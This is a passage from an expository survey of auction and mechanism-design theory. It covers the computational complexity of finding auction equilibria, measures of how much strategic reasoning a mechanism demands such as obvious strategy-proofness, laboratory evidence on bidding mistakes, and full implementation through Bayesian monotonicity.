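If bidder 1's distribution function is x² instead of x, then F₁/f₁ is φ₁/2, which leaves an extra term in the sum, and the shortcut fails. *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules* (Chen and Peng, 2023) lists only a few special cases in which the equilibrium is well understood, including bidders with identical distributions and two bidders with uniform ones. With n different bidders, there are n equations, one for each bidder, and each involves the strategies of all the other bidders.

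### Easy to check, hard to find

A formula is not essential if an algorithm can find the equilibrium in polynomial time. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) studies whether an algorithm can do this in a model with continuous values and a finite list of permitted bids, such as whole numbers of cents. A bidder's strategy is then a list of thresholds, the values at which the bidder moves up to the next bid.

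Finding one bidder's best reply is easy in this model. A bidder with value v who bids b has an expected payoff of (v − b)H(b), where H(b) is the chance of winning. Ties make H awkward to calculate, because the number of possible sets of tied rivals doubles with each additional rival. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues add the rivals one at a time and track only the probability that exactly k of those added so far have bid b and the rest have bid less. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of bidders. The expected payoff from each bid is a straight line in v, so the best reply at each value is the bid whose line is highest there. An algorithm can therefore quickly check whether a proposed set of strategies is an equilibrium, but it is difficult to find strategies that are all best replies to one another.

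The same paper gives an example with three bidders, uniform values between 0 and 1, and two permitted bids, 0 and 1/2. Suppose everybody bids 1/2 when their value is above t. A bid of 0 wins with probability t²/3, since both rivals must also bid 0 and the three then draw lots. A bid of 1/2 wins with probability (1 + t + t²)/3. A bidder whose value is exactly t must be indifferent, so

t × t² = (t − 1/2)(1 + t + t²),

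which simplifies to t² + t = 1, and t is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. This number is irrational although everything in the input is a simple fraction, so no algorithm that outputs fractions can state the equilibrium exactly. Most results therefore concern *ε-equilibria*, in which nobody can gain more than ε by changing their bid.

### Problems that always have a solution

Every auction in this model has an equilibrium. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove this with a continuous function that takes any valid list of thresholds and moves each threshold in the direction its bidder would prefer, producing another valid list. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the function leaves at least one list unchanged. That list is an equilibrium because no bidder wants to change their threshold. However, the theorem doesn't provide a quick way to find it.

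Christos Papadimitriou defined the class *PPAD* in 1994 for problems of this kind. The class is based on a search problem in a network with exponentially many points, where each point has at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out, and a fast procedure finds the neighbours of any given point. One point with an arrow out and none in is known, and the task is to find another end of a path. Another end must exist because following the arrows from the known point can never lead back to a visited point, which would need an extra arrow leading in, so the path has to stop somewhere. But the path may be exponentially long.

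A problem is in PPAD if a polynomial-time algorithm can translate it into the end-of-the-line problem, and it is *PPAD-complete* if every other problem in PPAD also translates into it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game without private information is PPAD-complete, and so is finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point. Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and such an algorithm would break several assumptions used in cryptography. A related class, *FIXP*, covers computing exact fixed points, including irrational ones.

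### How auctions imitate a circuit

To prove that an auction problem is PPAD-hard, researchers take a problem already known to be PPAD-hard and build an auction that encodes it. They usually start from a *generalised circuit*, in which each gate holds a number between 0 and 1. A NOT gate outputs 1 minus its input, and a SUM gate outputs the sum of its inputs, capped at 1. The circuit may contain loops, so one cannot evaluate the gates in order. For example, a NOT gate that receives its own output can only hold 1/2. For large circuits with many loops, finding numbers that satisfy every gate, even approximately, is PPAD-complete.

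Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, represent each number as the probability that a particular bidder chooses the higher of two possible bids. They begin with a simpler game in which everyone's value is fixed and known. Each bidder chooses a bid of 0 or 1, and then a small, randomly selected group competes in a first-price auction using those bids.

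Their NOT gate has an input bidder X, who values the item at 2, an output bidder Y, who values it at 4, and a helper H, who values it at 3. Two more bidders value it at 1/2 and always bid 0, because the rules forbid bidding above one's value. The groups meet with these relative frequencies:

| Group | X and H | Y and H | Y, H and the two zero bidders | H alone | Y alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
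| Frequency | 2 | 8 | 12 | 21 | 31 |

Let x, y and h be the probabilities that X, Y and H bid 1. When H meets X, H earns an average of 2 − x by bidding 1 and 3(1 − x)/2 by bidding 0. The difference, (1 + x)/2, counts twice. When H is alone, bidding 1 wastes 1, which counts 21 times. Over all the groups, H gains x + y − 1 by bidding 1 instead of 0. The same calculation for Y gives 1 − 2h.

Suppose x is 0.3. If y were above 0.7, H would always bid 1, so Y would do better to bid 0, and y would be 0. If y were below 0.7, H would always bid 0, so Y would do better to bid 1, and y would be 1. Each case contradicts its assumption about y, so in equilibrium y = 1 − x = 0.7, and H bids 1 half the time.

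Connecting the gates is harder than building them. An auction affects the incentives of everyone in it, so a gate can disturb the bidder who supplies its input. Chen and colleagues use two bidders for each number, one as the output of a gate and one as the input to other gates. They link the two with a copying device, a set of auctions whose effects on the copied bidder's incentives cancel exactly. These auctions occur much more often than the rest, so the other gates have little effect on the copying bidder.

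The last step turns this game into an auction with private values. Under the prior, only one group at a time has positive values, and everyone else has a value of zero. Bids of 0 and 1 in the game become bids of 1 and 2 in the auction, so bidders outside the group, who must bid 0, cannot tie with its members. Members can still bid 0, but doing so is almost worthless because they would at best share a tie with everyone else, including fifty extra bidders whose value is always zero.

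### First-price auctions, case by case

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues obtained the first hardness results in 2021, for *subjective* priors, where two bidders may hold different beliefs about the same rival. They proved that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some constant ε, even with five permitted bids, and that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete. Subjective priors keep the reduction's gates from interfering with each other, because a bidder in one gate can believe that everyone outside it has a value close to zero. Auction theory usually assumes a common prior, under which a reduction cannot isolate bidders in this way.

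Chen and Peng were the first to prove hardness with a common prior and independent values. In this setting, every bidder faces almost the same rivals, so it is difficult to make one bidder respond to only a few others. They used the tie-breaking rule to make bidders respond differently to different rivals. The rule specifies each bidder's chance of winning in every possible tie between two or three bidders. Under such rules, finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete if ε has to shrink as the number of bidders grows.

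Under the ordinary rule, where tied bidders have equal chances of winning, Chen and Peng found a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*. For any fixed ε, its running time grows as the fourth power of the number of bidders, but it may grow exponentially as ε shrinks. ε limits a bidder's gain only on average over that bidder's possible values, so a bidder with an unlikely value might gain more.

If values also come from a finite list, there may be no *pure* equilibrium, in which each bidder always makes the same bid for a given value. Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* that, with subjective priors, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard but a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. A *mixed* equilibrium, in which bidders may randomise, always exists,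 and finding one is PPAD-complete.

A year later, in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025) showed, without relying on subjective beliefs or unusual tie-breaking, that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard when the bidders share a correlated prior. They built an auction from a logical formula so that it has a pure equilibrium only if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. They also found approximation schemes for affiliated values when the bidders are symmetric or few. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues settled the complexity of finding a mixed equilibrium with a correlated prior, proving the problem PPAD-complete for a constant ε, even with only three permitted bids.

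The most favourable result is for bidders whose values are drawn independently from a single distribution. In *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that starts by guessing the equilibrium payoff of a bidder with the highest possible value. The highest bid must earn that bidder the guessed payoff, which fixes the threshold value above which bidders use it. A bidder at this threshold must be indifferent between the highest bid and the next one down, which fixes the next threshold, and the same step repeats down to the lowest threshold. A guess of 0 puts the lowest threshold at zero and a guess of 1 puts it above zero, so the algorithm repeatedly halves the range of guesses until the lowest threshold is only just above zero. This gives an approximate equilibrium. Each halving adds a binary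 digit of accuracy, so even a very small ε requires little extra time.

When any bid is allowed, the symmetric equilibrium has an exact formula, but evaluating it can still be slow. If the algorithm can only query individual values of the distribution function, the number of queries it needs is at least proportional to 1/ε.

| Year | Prior | Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Subjective, continuous values | Find a pure ε-equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues |
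| 2023 | Common, independent, special tie-breaking | Find a pure ε-equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Chen and Peng |
| 2023 | Common, independent, ordinary tie-breaking | Find a pure ε-equilibrium | Approximation scheme | Chen and Peng |
| 2024 | Subjective, finitely many values | Decide whether a pure equilibrium exists | NP-complete | Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues |
| 2024 | Subjective, finitely many values | Find a mixed ε-equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues |
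| 2025 | Common, correlated, finitely many values | Decide whether a pure equilibrium exists | NP-hard | Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Common, independent, identical distributions | Find a symmetric ε-equilibrium | Polynomial time | Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues |
| October 2026 | Common, correlated, finitely many values | Find a mixed ε-equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Chen and colleagues |

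The main open case is the one with independent values from different distributions, a common prior and ordinary tie-breaking. This is the many-bidder version of the two coupled equations, and much of auction theory relies on it. Chen and colleagues called its complexity "wide open" in October 2026. The following month, Shimizu (2026) reviewed the known results on first-price auctions in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* and listed none that settles it. Approximation schemes exist for this case, so the main unknown is whether a fast algorithm can also reach high accuracy. If the problem is hard, it must be because the bidders' distributions differ, since the algorithm for identical distributions is fast.

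### Second-price auctions without dominance

Second-price auctions lose their dominant strategies when a bidder's value for one item depends on which others she wins. Suppose a collector wants either of two paintings but not both, and they are sold at the same time in separate second-price auctions. If she bids her full value for each, she may have to pay for both, but if she bids on only one, she may miss a bargain on the other. Her best bids depend on the prices she expects, and therefore on the other bidders' strategies.

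Cai and Papadimitriou, in *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity*, proved that computing a Bayes–Nash equilibrium in simultaneous Bayesian auctions is hard for the class *PP*. A typical problem in PP is to decide whether more than half of an exponentially large set of cases have some property, and researchers believe PP is much larger than NP. Finding even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard if the permitted error is small enough. Feldman, Fu and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*, give lower bounds on the welfare of every equilibrium without computing any, so a designer may still be able to say something about the outcome.

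Budgets can also remove dominant strategies, because money spent on one item is no longer available for another. Advertisers often use software that multiplies all their values by a common factor and adjusts that factor to fit their budget, which is called *pacing*. Other software keeps bids fixed and varies the probability of taking part, which is called *throttling*. Shimizu proved that finding an exact throttling equilibrium in second-price auctions is FIXP-complete, even if no item receives more than three positive bids. The same is true of pacing when advertisers require a minimum return on their spending.

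An equilibrium can be hard to compute when no strategy is dominant, but it is not always. When bidders have budgets, computing one can be easier for a first-price auction than for a second-price auction. Shimizu reports earlier work showing that first-price pacing has a unique set of equilibrium factors, which an algorithm can find in polynomial time by solving a convex optimisation problem. For second-price pacing, finding any equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and finding the one with the highest revenue is NP-hard.

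### Bidders who learn

These hardness results may not matter to real bidders. PPAD-completeness concerns the worst case, and the auctions used to prove it encode circuits and have many bidders whose values follow a contrived prior, unlike a sale of land to four builders. Bidders also usually bid, see what happens and adjust, rather than solve equations. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) separates the worst-case complexity of equilibrium from the question of whether learning algorithms converge to one when they play against each other. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022), which applies online learning to auctions, adds that little is known about the complexity of equilibria in most auctions of several items.

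The two questions are related, though, because learning is itself a computation. If a simple learning rule brought bidders close to equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds in every auction, a computer could solve a PPAD-complete problem quickly by simulating the bidders. Unless PPAD-complete problems have fast algorithms, learning must sometimes be very slow or fail to get close to equilibrium. Cai and Papadimitriou conclude that it is "quite problematic" to assume that rational agents will arrive at the equilibria of simultaneous auctions. An economist who predicts revenue from an equilibrium assumes that the bidders have found it, which is hard to defend if no known method could have found it in the time available.

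Learning may instead lead to a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator draws a list of bids from a known distribution and privately recommends one to each bidder, and no bidder can gain by disobeying. Some simple learning rules approach such an equilibrium without a mediator, because past play coordinates the bidders. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2024) show that an algorithm can find an exact correlated equilibrium of a first-price auction with finitely many values in polynomial time, even with subjective priors. Every Bayes–Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but there may be many others, so the prediction is easier to compute but less precise.

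The objection is most convincing for auctions with few bidders or similar bidders, where fast algorithms exist and learning is more likely to reach equilibrium. In a large auction with correlated values, a forecast based on Bayes–Nash equilibrium needs separate evidence that bidders play that equilibrium.

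## How much reasoning a mechanism asks of its participants

Hardness results about equilibrium concern the number of steps a computer needs, but people face other obstacles. They may have to guess what a rival believes, compare two bids case by case, or plan several moves ahead. Economists have proposed several ways to compare mechanisms by these demands. Some apply to mechanisms without dominant strategies, while others distinguish easy from difficult mechanisms among those that are DSIC, which this literature calls *strategy-proof*.

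### Beliefs, but not beliefs about beliefs

In the double auction between a buyer and a seller, the seller wants to ask just under what the buyer offers. To predict the offer, she has to consider what the buyer expects her to ask, which depends on what he thinks she expects, and so on. Börgers and Li (2019), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, define a class of mechanisms in which nobody has to reason past the first step. Each participant has a belief about the others' preferences and is certain that they are rational, meaning that they never use a weakly dominated strategy (one that another strategy always matches and sometimes beats). The others may still have several strategies left. The mechanism is *strategically simple* if, for every such belief, the participant has one strategy that is best whichever of those remaining strategies the others use.

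In trade, for example, a designer who wants dominant strategies, voluntary trade and a balanced budget can only post a price. If the price is 60, a seller who values the item at 20 and a buyer who values it at 50 do not trade. Suppose the seller may instead lower the price. The buyer's decision is as easy as before, since he should accept any price up to his value. The seller no longer has a dominant strategy, but she only needs a belief about the buyer's value, not about what he believes about her. If she thinks his value is 50 with probability 3/4 and 80 with probability 1/4, asking 60 earns her 10 on average and asking 50 earns her 30, so she cuts the price and they trade. If she thinks the probabilities are 1/5 and 4/5, she expects 32 from asking 60 and 30 from asking 50, so she keeps the price at 60.

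Every trade that would happen at the posted price also happens under the cap, but the cap may not add any. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the seller knows this, her best price is never below 1/2, so a cap of 1/2 works exactly like a posted price of 1/2. Börgers and Li prove that in their trading model every strategically simple mechanism is equivalent to one in which one side proposes a price or refuses to trade, and the other side accepts or rejects.

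The class is much larger than the DSIC class in voting, where only dictatorship is DSIC when there are three or more alternatives. Börgers and Li describe a rule that treats two voters alike. Each can vote for a, or cast a strong or weak vote for b or c. If either votes for a, a wins. If both vote for b or both vote for c, that alternative wins. If one votes for b and the other for c, a strong vote beats a weak one, two weak votes elect b, and two strong votes elect a.

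Under this rule, every voter has a dominant strategy except one who ranks c above b above a. Suppose she values them at 1, 0.4 and 0. The strength of her vote for c matters only if the other voter votes for b. When he does, his dominant strategy is a strong vote if c is his last choice and a weak vote if a is. Against his strong vote, her strong vote produces a and her weak vote produces b. Against his weak vote, her strong vote produces c and her weak vote produces b. If she thinks he ranks b first and c last with probability 0.2, and b first and a last with probability 0.3, her expected value from these cases is 0.3 with a strong vote and 0.2 with a weak one, so she votes strongly. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, she votes weakly. A drawback of the rule is that two strong votes can elect a when both voters prefer b to a.

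If the possible preferences and beliefs are varied enough, a mechanism is strategically simple exactly when every combination of rankings has a *local dictator*, a person whose choice settles the outcome once everyone discards their weakly dominated strategies. The local dictator can differ from one combination of rankings to another.

Strategic simplicity is a yes-or-no test that every DSIC mechanism passes, so it does not rank mechanisms within that class. Counting the levels of belief that matter would give a finer scale, but the count can be higher than it first appears. Suppose three people take turns striking out one of four alternatives. The last person needs no beliefs. The second needs a belief about the last person's preferences, and because the first person's choice may reveal something about those preferences, the second also has to consider what the first believed.

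### The worst case against the best case

A participant with a dominant strategy does not need beliefs about other people, but still has to notice that the strategy is dominant. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposes a cruder test. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, compared with any other strategy from the point where the two first prescribe different actions, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the other's best. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* (OSP) if every participant has such a strategy.

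Suppose a bidder values an item at $10. In an ascending auction with the price at $7, quitting now earns her nothing. If she stays and plans to quit at $10, at worst she also earns nothing. Once the price is above $10, quitting earns nothing, and staying earns at best nothing. The ascending auction is therefore OSP. A sealed second-price auction is DSIC but not OSP. A bid of $11 might win at a price close to zero, while a bid of $10 might lose, so the best case of the wrong bid is better than the worst case of the right one. To see that $10 is the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid, which economists call *contingent reasoning*.

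Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone who cannot reason contingently can recognise it as dominant. Such a person knows which outcomes each strategy might lead to, but not which outcome of one strategy corresponds to which outcome of another when the others' behaviour is held fixed. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) points out that obviously strategy-proof (OSP) mechanisms also protect against some collusion, since no group can deviate and make all its members strictly better off.

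Requiring OSP leaves fewer mechanisms to choose from. For selling a single item, Li shows that OSP permits essentially only generalised clock auctions. When three or more people each own an object and want to swap, no OSP mechanism reproduces *top trading cycles*, a standard DSIC procedure that carries out exchanges in closed loops. When several items are substitutes and types are independent, there is always an OSP mechanism that achieves at least half of the maximum expected welfare.

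OSP also assumes that people can plan all their own future moves. If White can force a win in chess, any winning strategy is obviously dominant, since its worst case is a win, but chess is still hard to play. *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) therefore varies how many of their own future moves people can plan. An action must be at least as good as any alternative whatever happens at the moves outside this planning horizon, including the participant's own mistakes. An unlimited horizon gives OSP, a horizon of one move gives *one-step simplicity*, and a horizon of zero gives *strong obvious strategy-proofness*.

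The ascending auction is one-step simple. At $7, a bidder with value $10 can plan to quit at the next price, so staying cannot hurt her. The auction is not strongly OSP, because without a plan, the worst case of staying is that she forgets to quit and pays more than $10. A posted price is strongly OSP. Because the standards are nested, an OSP mechanism can be graded by the shortest planning horizon it requires. However, many mechanisms share a grade, and the scale does not cover DSIC mechanisms that are not OSP.

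### Scoring strategy-proof mechanisms

Lea Nagel and Roberto Saitto have proposed a measure that gives every strategy-proof mechanism a numerical score. According to Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, the resulting order is complete. Roughly, the score counts the options that remain after a participant discards every option whose best case is no better than another option's worst case. Suppose a bidder values an item at $3.50 in a sealed second-price auction with whole-dollar bids from $0 to $7, where a tie means no sale. The dominant bid is $4, but the bidder can discard only the bid of $0, which can never win. Each of the other seven bids might win at a price of zero, so the bidder has to reason about cases to choose among them. Among mechanisms that sell several identical units with Vickrey payments, the Ausubel auction, in which the price rises and bidders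 say how many units they still want, has the lowest score.

Zhang objects that this score can be high for easy games and low for hard ones. Suppose two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number plus 20 times the other's. Adding one to your number always earns you one more, so 10 is clearly best. But picking 10 can earn you as little as 10, and picking 9 can earn you as much as 209. Comparing the worst case of one choice with the best case of another therefore rules out nothing, and the game gets the maximum score of 11. A Sudoku puzzle with one solution has no other player, so there is only one case to consider. It therefore gets the minimum score of 1 and is even strongly OSP.

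A mechanism passes Zhang's alternative test if a participant can reach the dominant strategy through a series of small improvements. In the auction with value $3.50, a participant comparing bids of $4 and $7 must check rival bids of $4, $5 and $6, but one comparing $4 and $5 must check only a rival bid of $4. From any starting bid, moving one dollar at a time to a better bid leads to $4. The number game also passes, but Sudoku fails because correcting one of two wrong cells earns nothing. The result depends on which strategies count as neighbours, so the test does not produce a complete ranking.

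### Comparing mechanisms that people can manipulate

Many school-admission systems are not strategy-proof, and a city may want to know whether a reform at least reduces the reasons to lie. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez proposed a way to compare such systems in 2013. Rule A is at least as manipulable as rule B if, for every set of true preferences under which somebody could gain by lying in B when the others are honest, somebody could also gain by lying in A. Rule A is more manipulable if there is also a set of true preferences under which somebody could gain by lying in A but nobody could in B.

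Suppose three students choose in a fixed order among schools a, b and c, each with one place, and a computer assigns each student the best remaining school on their list. If students can list only one school, the second student has a reason to lie whenever the first has the same favourite. If they can list two, the second student always gets one of their top two choices, and only the third student can have a reason to lie. Whenever the third student does, some student would also gain by lying under one-school lists, so allowing longer lists makes the system less manipulable.

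This is a partial order. It does not rank two rules if each can be manipulated in some case where the other cannot. It also ignores how much a participant can gain by lying and how hard it is to work out which lie to tell, and it treats all strategy-proof rules as equal.

Azevedo and Budish, in *Strategyproofness in the Large*, ask whether the reason to lie disappears in a large market. Their test requires truth-telling to be dominant for someone who treats the mechanism's prices, or price-like quantities such as admission cut-offs, as independent of their own report. In a large enough market, honesty must then be within any chosen ε of optimal, on average over the others' reports. Suppose 100 bidders with independent uniform values compete for 50 identical items, and all winners pay the lowest winning bid. If the others are honest, a bidder can reduce her price by at most the gap between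 the 49th and 50th highest rival bids, which averages 1/100 and shrinks as the market grows. This auction passes the test. It would fail if winners paid their own bids, because a bidder with value 0.8 would earn nothing by bidding 0.8 but would almost always win with a bid of 0.65, and she would still gain from underbidding in a larger market. The test again only sorts mechanisms into those that pass and those that fail, without ranking them.

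### Mistakes in the laboratory

People often miss dominant strategies. In 1987, Kagel, Harstad and Levin found that subjects in sealed second-price auctions bid more than their values, while subjects in ascending auctions played the dominant strategy far more often. They compared only two groups per format. Cason and Plott (2014) tested a simpler version in which a subject names a selling price for a card and a random offer replaces the rival bids. Zhang reports that five in six subjects got their first price wrong, although they knew the card was worth exactly two dollars.

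Li ran a larger comparison at Ohio State University in 2015, with 144 subjects in 36 fixed groups of four. The groups played ten rounds, half of them in a sealed second-price auction and the other half in an ascending clock auction. Values ranged from $10 to $130. All groups then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant of their auction, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3. The table shows the average distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone played the dominant strategy.

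| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar variant | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar variant | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

These errors are large, since a winner whose opponents play dominant strategies expects a profit of only about $4. The difference persists in the variant, so familiarity with ascending auctions does not explain it.

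The same subjects also played a *serial dictatorship*, in which people receive prizes in order of priority. When they submitted ranked lists of four cash prizes, 36% of games ended in the wrong outcome, compared with 7% in the OSP version, where they took turns picking a prize. Li repeated the comparison in 2017 with 404 new subjects, a single round and stakes twelve times as high, and the error rates were 40% and 8%. Subjects who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average. Standard theories of limited strategic thinking, such as level-k reasoning, do not explain these results because they predict dominant-strategy play in every strategy-proof mechanism.

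### Why the clock helps

Li's clock auction differed from the sealed auction in several ways, and a 2022 experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch measured their effects separately. In one treatment, subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising clock determine the result. This is still a sealed second-price auction, so it is not OSP, but Zhang reports that it removed about half of the gap between the two auctions in deviations from truthful bidding. Letting subjects bid during the clock, which makes the auction OSP, removed a further 12%, which was not statistically significant. Showing them when rivals quit accounted for almost 40% of the gap, although this information is irrelevant to a bidder who knows her own value.

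Zhang's explanation is that a clock draws attention to the choice between one price and the next. Subjects may also have learned from watching their bids play out, since the benefit appeared about one round late. Explaining the incentives did less. In *Strategyproofness*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas tested telling a participant first which outcomes the others' reports leave open to her, and then that her own report selects the best of them. In a second-price auction with five bidders, this means telling her that her rivals set a price and her bid only decides whether she buys at it, which is the usual proof of dominance in plain words. This description did not improve bidding, although a similar one helped in a voting mechanism. *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler* reports that a new description of *top trading cycles* did increase truth-telling, more so among numerate subjects.

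OSP seems to matter more in matching. Bó and Hakimov (2024) compared ranked lists with a procedure in which people pick one object at a time but may lose it and have to pick again. That procedure is not OSP. Zhang gives these rates of truthful play, in percent:

| Rule | Ranked list | Pick an object | OSP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 72 | 75 | 98 |
| Top trading cycles, acyclic priorities | 56 | 67 | 77 |
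| Top trading cycles, cyclic priorities | 35 | 55 | None exists |

The increase from 72% to 75% was not significant. The OSP versions produced the most truthful play, but participants did not receive better objects than when they picked one at a time. Many of the remaining mistakes under the picking procedure apparently did not affect what participants received.

### Does dominance make play easier?

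A dominant strategy can help people behave as theory predicts. *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Nagel and Saitto, 2025) cites evidence that behaviour is closer to theory when one person divides a sum of money with another than when the other person can reject the division and leave both with nothing. Only the first game gives the divider a dominant strategy. But a dominant strategy that people do not recognise may help less than useful information. Kagel and Levin (2009) found that bidders in the Ausubel auction bid closer to their true values when they could see others drop out, even though this information makes truthful bidding an ex post equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy. Students who applied to one college at a time and saw each result also followed the straightforward strategy more often than students who submitted a list.

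Nagel and Saitto suggest that people tend to overlook that others may react to their moves in strange ways, like Bob's plan to bid 9 only if Alice says 8. They call a mechanism *as-if dominant* if everyone has a strategy that would be dominant if the others could act only on their own private information, and if every combination of such strategies is an ex post equilibrium. They show that eBay's format, which reveals the losing bids but hides the highest one, reveals as much as possible while keeping this property. If bidders could also see the highest bid, those who could not profitably beat it would have no strict incentive to bid their true values, although their bids might still affect the price.

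No measure predicts mistakes well in every setting. Strategic simplicity, manipulability and strategy-proofness in the large do not distinguish between strategy-proof mechanisms, so they cannot explain why clock auctions work better than sealed-bid auctions. Börgers and Li note that strategic simplicity still needs an experimental test, perhaps one in which the experimenter explains the reasoning to subjects. OSP correctly predicted which mechanism would do better in all three of Shengwu Li's comparisons, and it has the best record in serial dictatorship, but it does not explain why a clock that runs after bidding helps so much. Zhang's account fits that result better, but it does not explain why seeing rivals quit helps, or why people overbid more often than they underbid.

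Breaking a decision into easy steps can improve individual choices without improving the final allocation. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2026) tested an OSP procedure for rationing a good, in which participants repeatedly decide whether to stop or let their allocation move by one more unit. More of the participants' actions were consistent with the dominant strategy than when they reported the amount they wanted. But the procedure did not produce the intended allocation more often, because participants had to make several decisions and their mistakes accumulated.

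## Several equilibria: ruling out or bounding the bad ones

A BIC mechanism may have other equilibria besides truth-telling, so even participants who reason without mistakes can end up with a bad outcome. *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (Yan, 2024) gives an example with two analysts. Each privately sees a signal that demand for a product is high or low, and the firm's board wants to know both signals. Suppose each signal is equally likely to be high or low, and the two agree with probability 0.8. The analysts care only about money, and the board pays each of them 10 if their reports match. If one analyst is honest, the other expects 8 from honesty and 2 from lying, so the mechanism is BIC. But if both always report high demand, each receives 10 and the board learns nothing. The analysts earn more in this equilibrium than in the honest one, so the board has little reason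 to expect honesty. In a third equilibrium, both always report the opposite of what they saw, and each expects 8, the same as from honesty.

A designer can change the mechanism until the bad equilibria disappear, or keep a simple mechanism and prove that even its worst equilibrium is tolerable.

### Full implementation

A mechanism *fully implements* a decision rule if it has an equilibrium and every equilibrium produces the outcomes the rule prescribes. Designers usually achieve this by letting participants object. Someone who believes the others are lying can ask the designer to apply a different rule to their reports. The designer grants the request only if the objector could not gain from the new rule if everyone else were honest.

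In Yan's example, the board wants to leave the market if the senior analyst's signal is low, invest if both analysts' signals are high, and otherwise change nothing. Suppose a compliance officer with no private information gets a payoff of 2 if the board leaves, 1 if it changes nothing and 0 if it invests. She can object by asking the board to leave if both reports are high and invest otherwise. If the analysts are honest, objecting would lower her expected payoff from 1.1 to 0.8. If they always report high demand, objecting would raise her payoff from 0 to 2, so she objects, and that equilibrium disappears.

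The same method cannot remove the equilibrium in which both analysts always lie. When both lie, each pair of reports is exactly as likely as when both are honest, so any request that would benefit the officer would also benefit her if the analysts were honest. The analysts can't object either, because an analyst with a high signal and a lying colleague expects the same reports as one with a low signal and an honest colleague.

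The general requirement is *Bayesian monotonicity*. Let F be the decision rule, let uᵢ(tᵢ; x) be type tᵢ's payoff from outcome x, and let a deception α specify which type each participant reports for each true type. F is Bayesian monotonic if, for every deception that changes some outcome, there are a participant i and a rule y, depending only on the others' reports, such that

E[uᵢ(tᵢ; F(t))] ≥ E[uᵢ(tᵢ; y(t₋ᵢ))] for every tᵢ, and

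E[uᵢ(tᵢ; F(α(t)))] < E[uᵢ(tᵢ; y(α₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)))] for some tᵢ.

The first line prevents false alarms, and the second gives somebody a reason to object to the deception.

No mechanism can fully implement a rule that lacks this property. Suppose a mechanism fully implements F, and let s be one of its equilibria. If everyone follows s as though their type were the one α assigns them, the outcome is F(α(t)). This differs from F(t) for some types, so the behaviour cannot be an equilibrium. Some type of some participant i must therefore have a better message m. Let y(t₋ᵢ) be the outcome of m when the others have types t₋ᵢ and follow s. The first line holds because s is an equilibrium, so no type of i gains by sending m against it. The second holds because m is a profitable reply to the deception.

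Postlewaite and Schmeidler (1986) and Palfrey and Srivastava (1989) developed Bayesian monotonicity. Jackson (1991) proved that this condition and Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) are together necessary and sufficient for full implementation when there are at least three participants and, whatever the outcome, at least two of them would like to change it.

Yan finds that better-informed participants can help the designer meet the condition. Suppose the CEO values investing at 2, no change at 1 and leaving at 0, and receives a hint that two high signals have probability 0.5 and two low signals 0.3. She can ask the board to swap its decisions for these two cases. The swap lowers her expected payoff by 0.4 if the analysts are honest and raises it by 0.4 if they always lie. But extra information can also destroy the honest equilibrium, because truth-telling must now be best after every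 possible hint, not just on average. Yan therefore gives hints only to participants for whom truth-telling is already dominant.

### Integer games and the replies to them

Jackson's theorem needs a mechanism that works in every setting it covers, and the standard construction is strange. Each participant reports a type and may add an alternative rule or a whole number. If nobody adds anything, the mechanism applies F. If exactly one participant adds a rule that passes the test, the mechanism applies that rule. If two or more add something, the one with the largest number gets their favourite outcome. In equilibrium, at most one participant adds anything, because otherwise a loser could have named a larger number.

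Critics object that this *integer game* removes bad equilibria by starting a contest where nobody has a best reply. People in such a contest would still do something, and the theory does not predict what. Versions with finitely many numbers avoid the endless escalation but usually create new equilibria in which people randomise.

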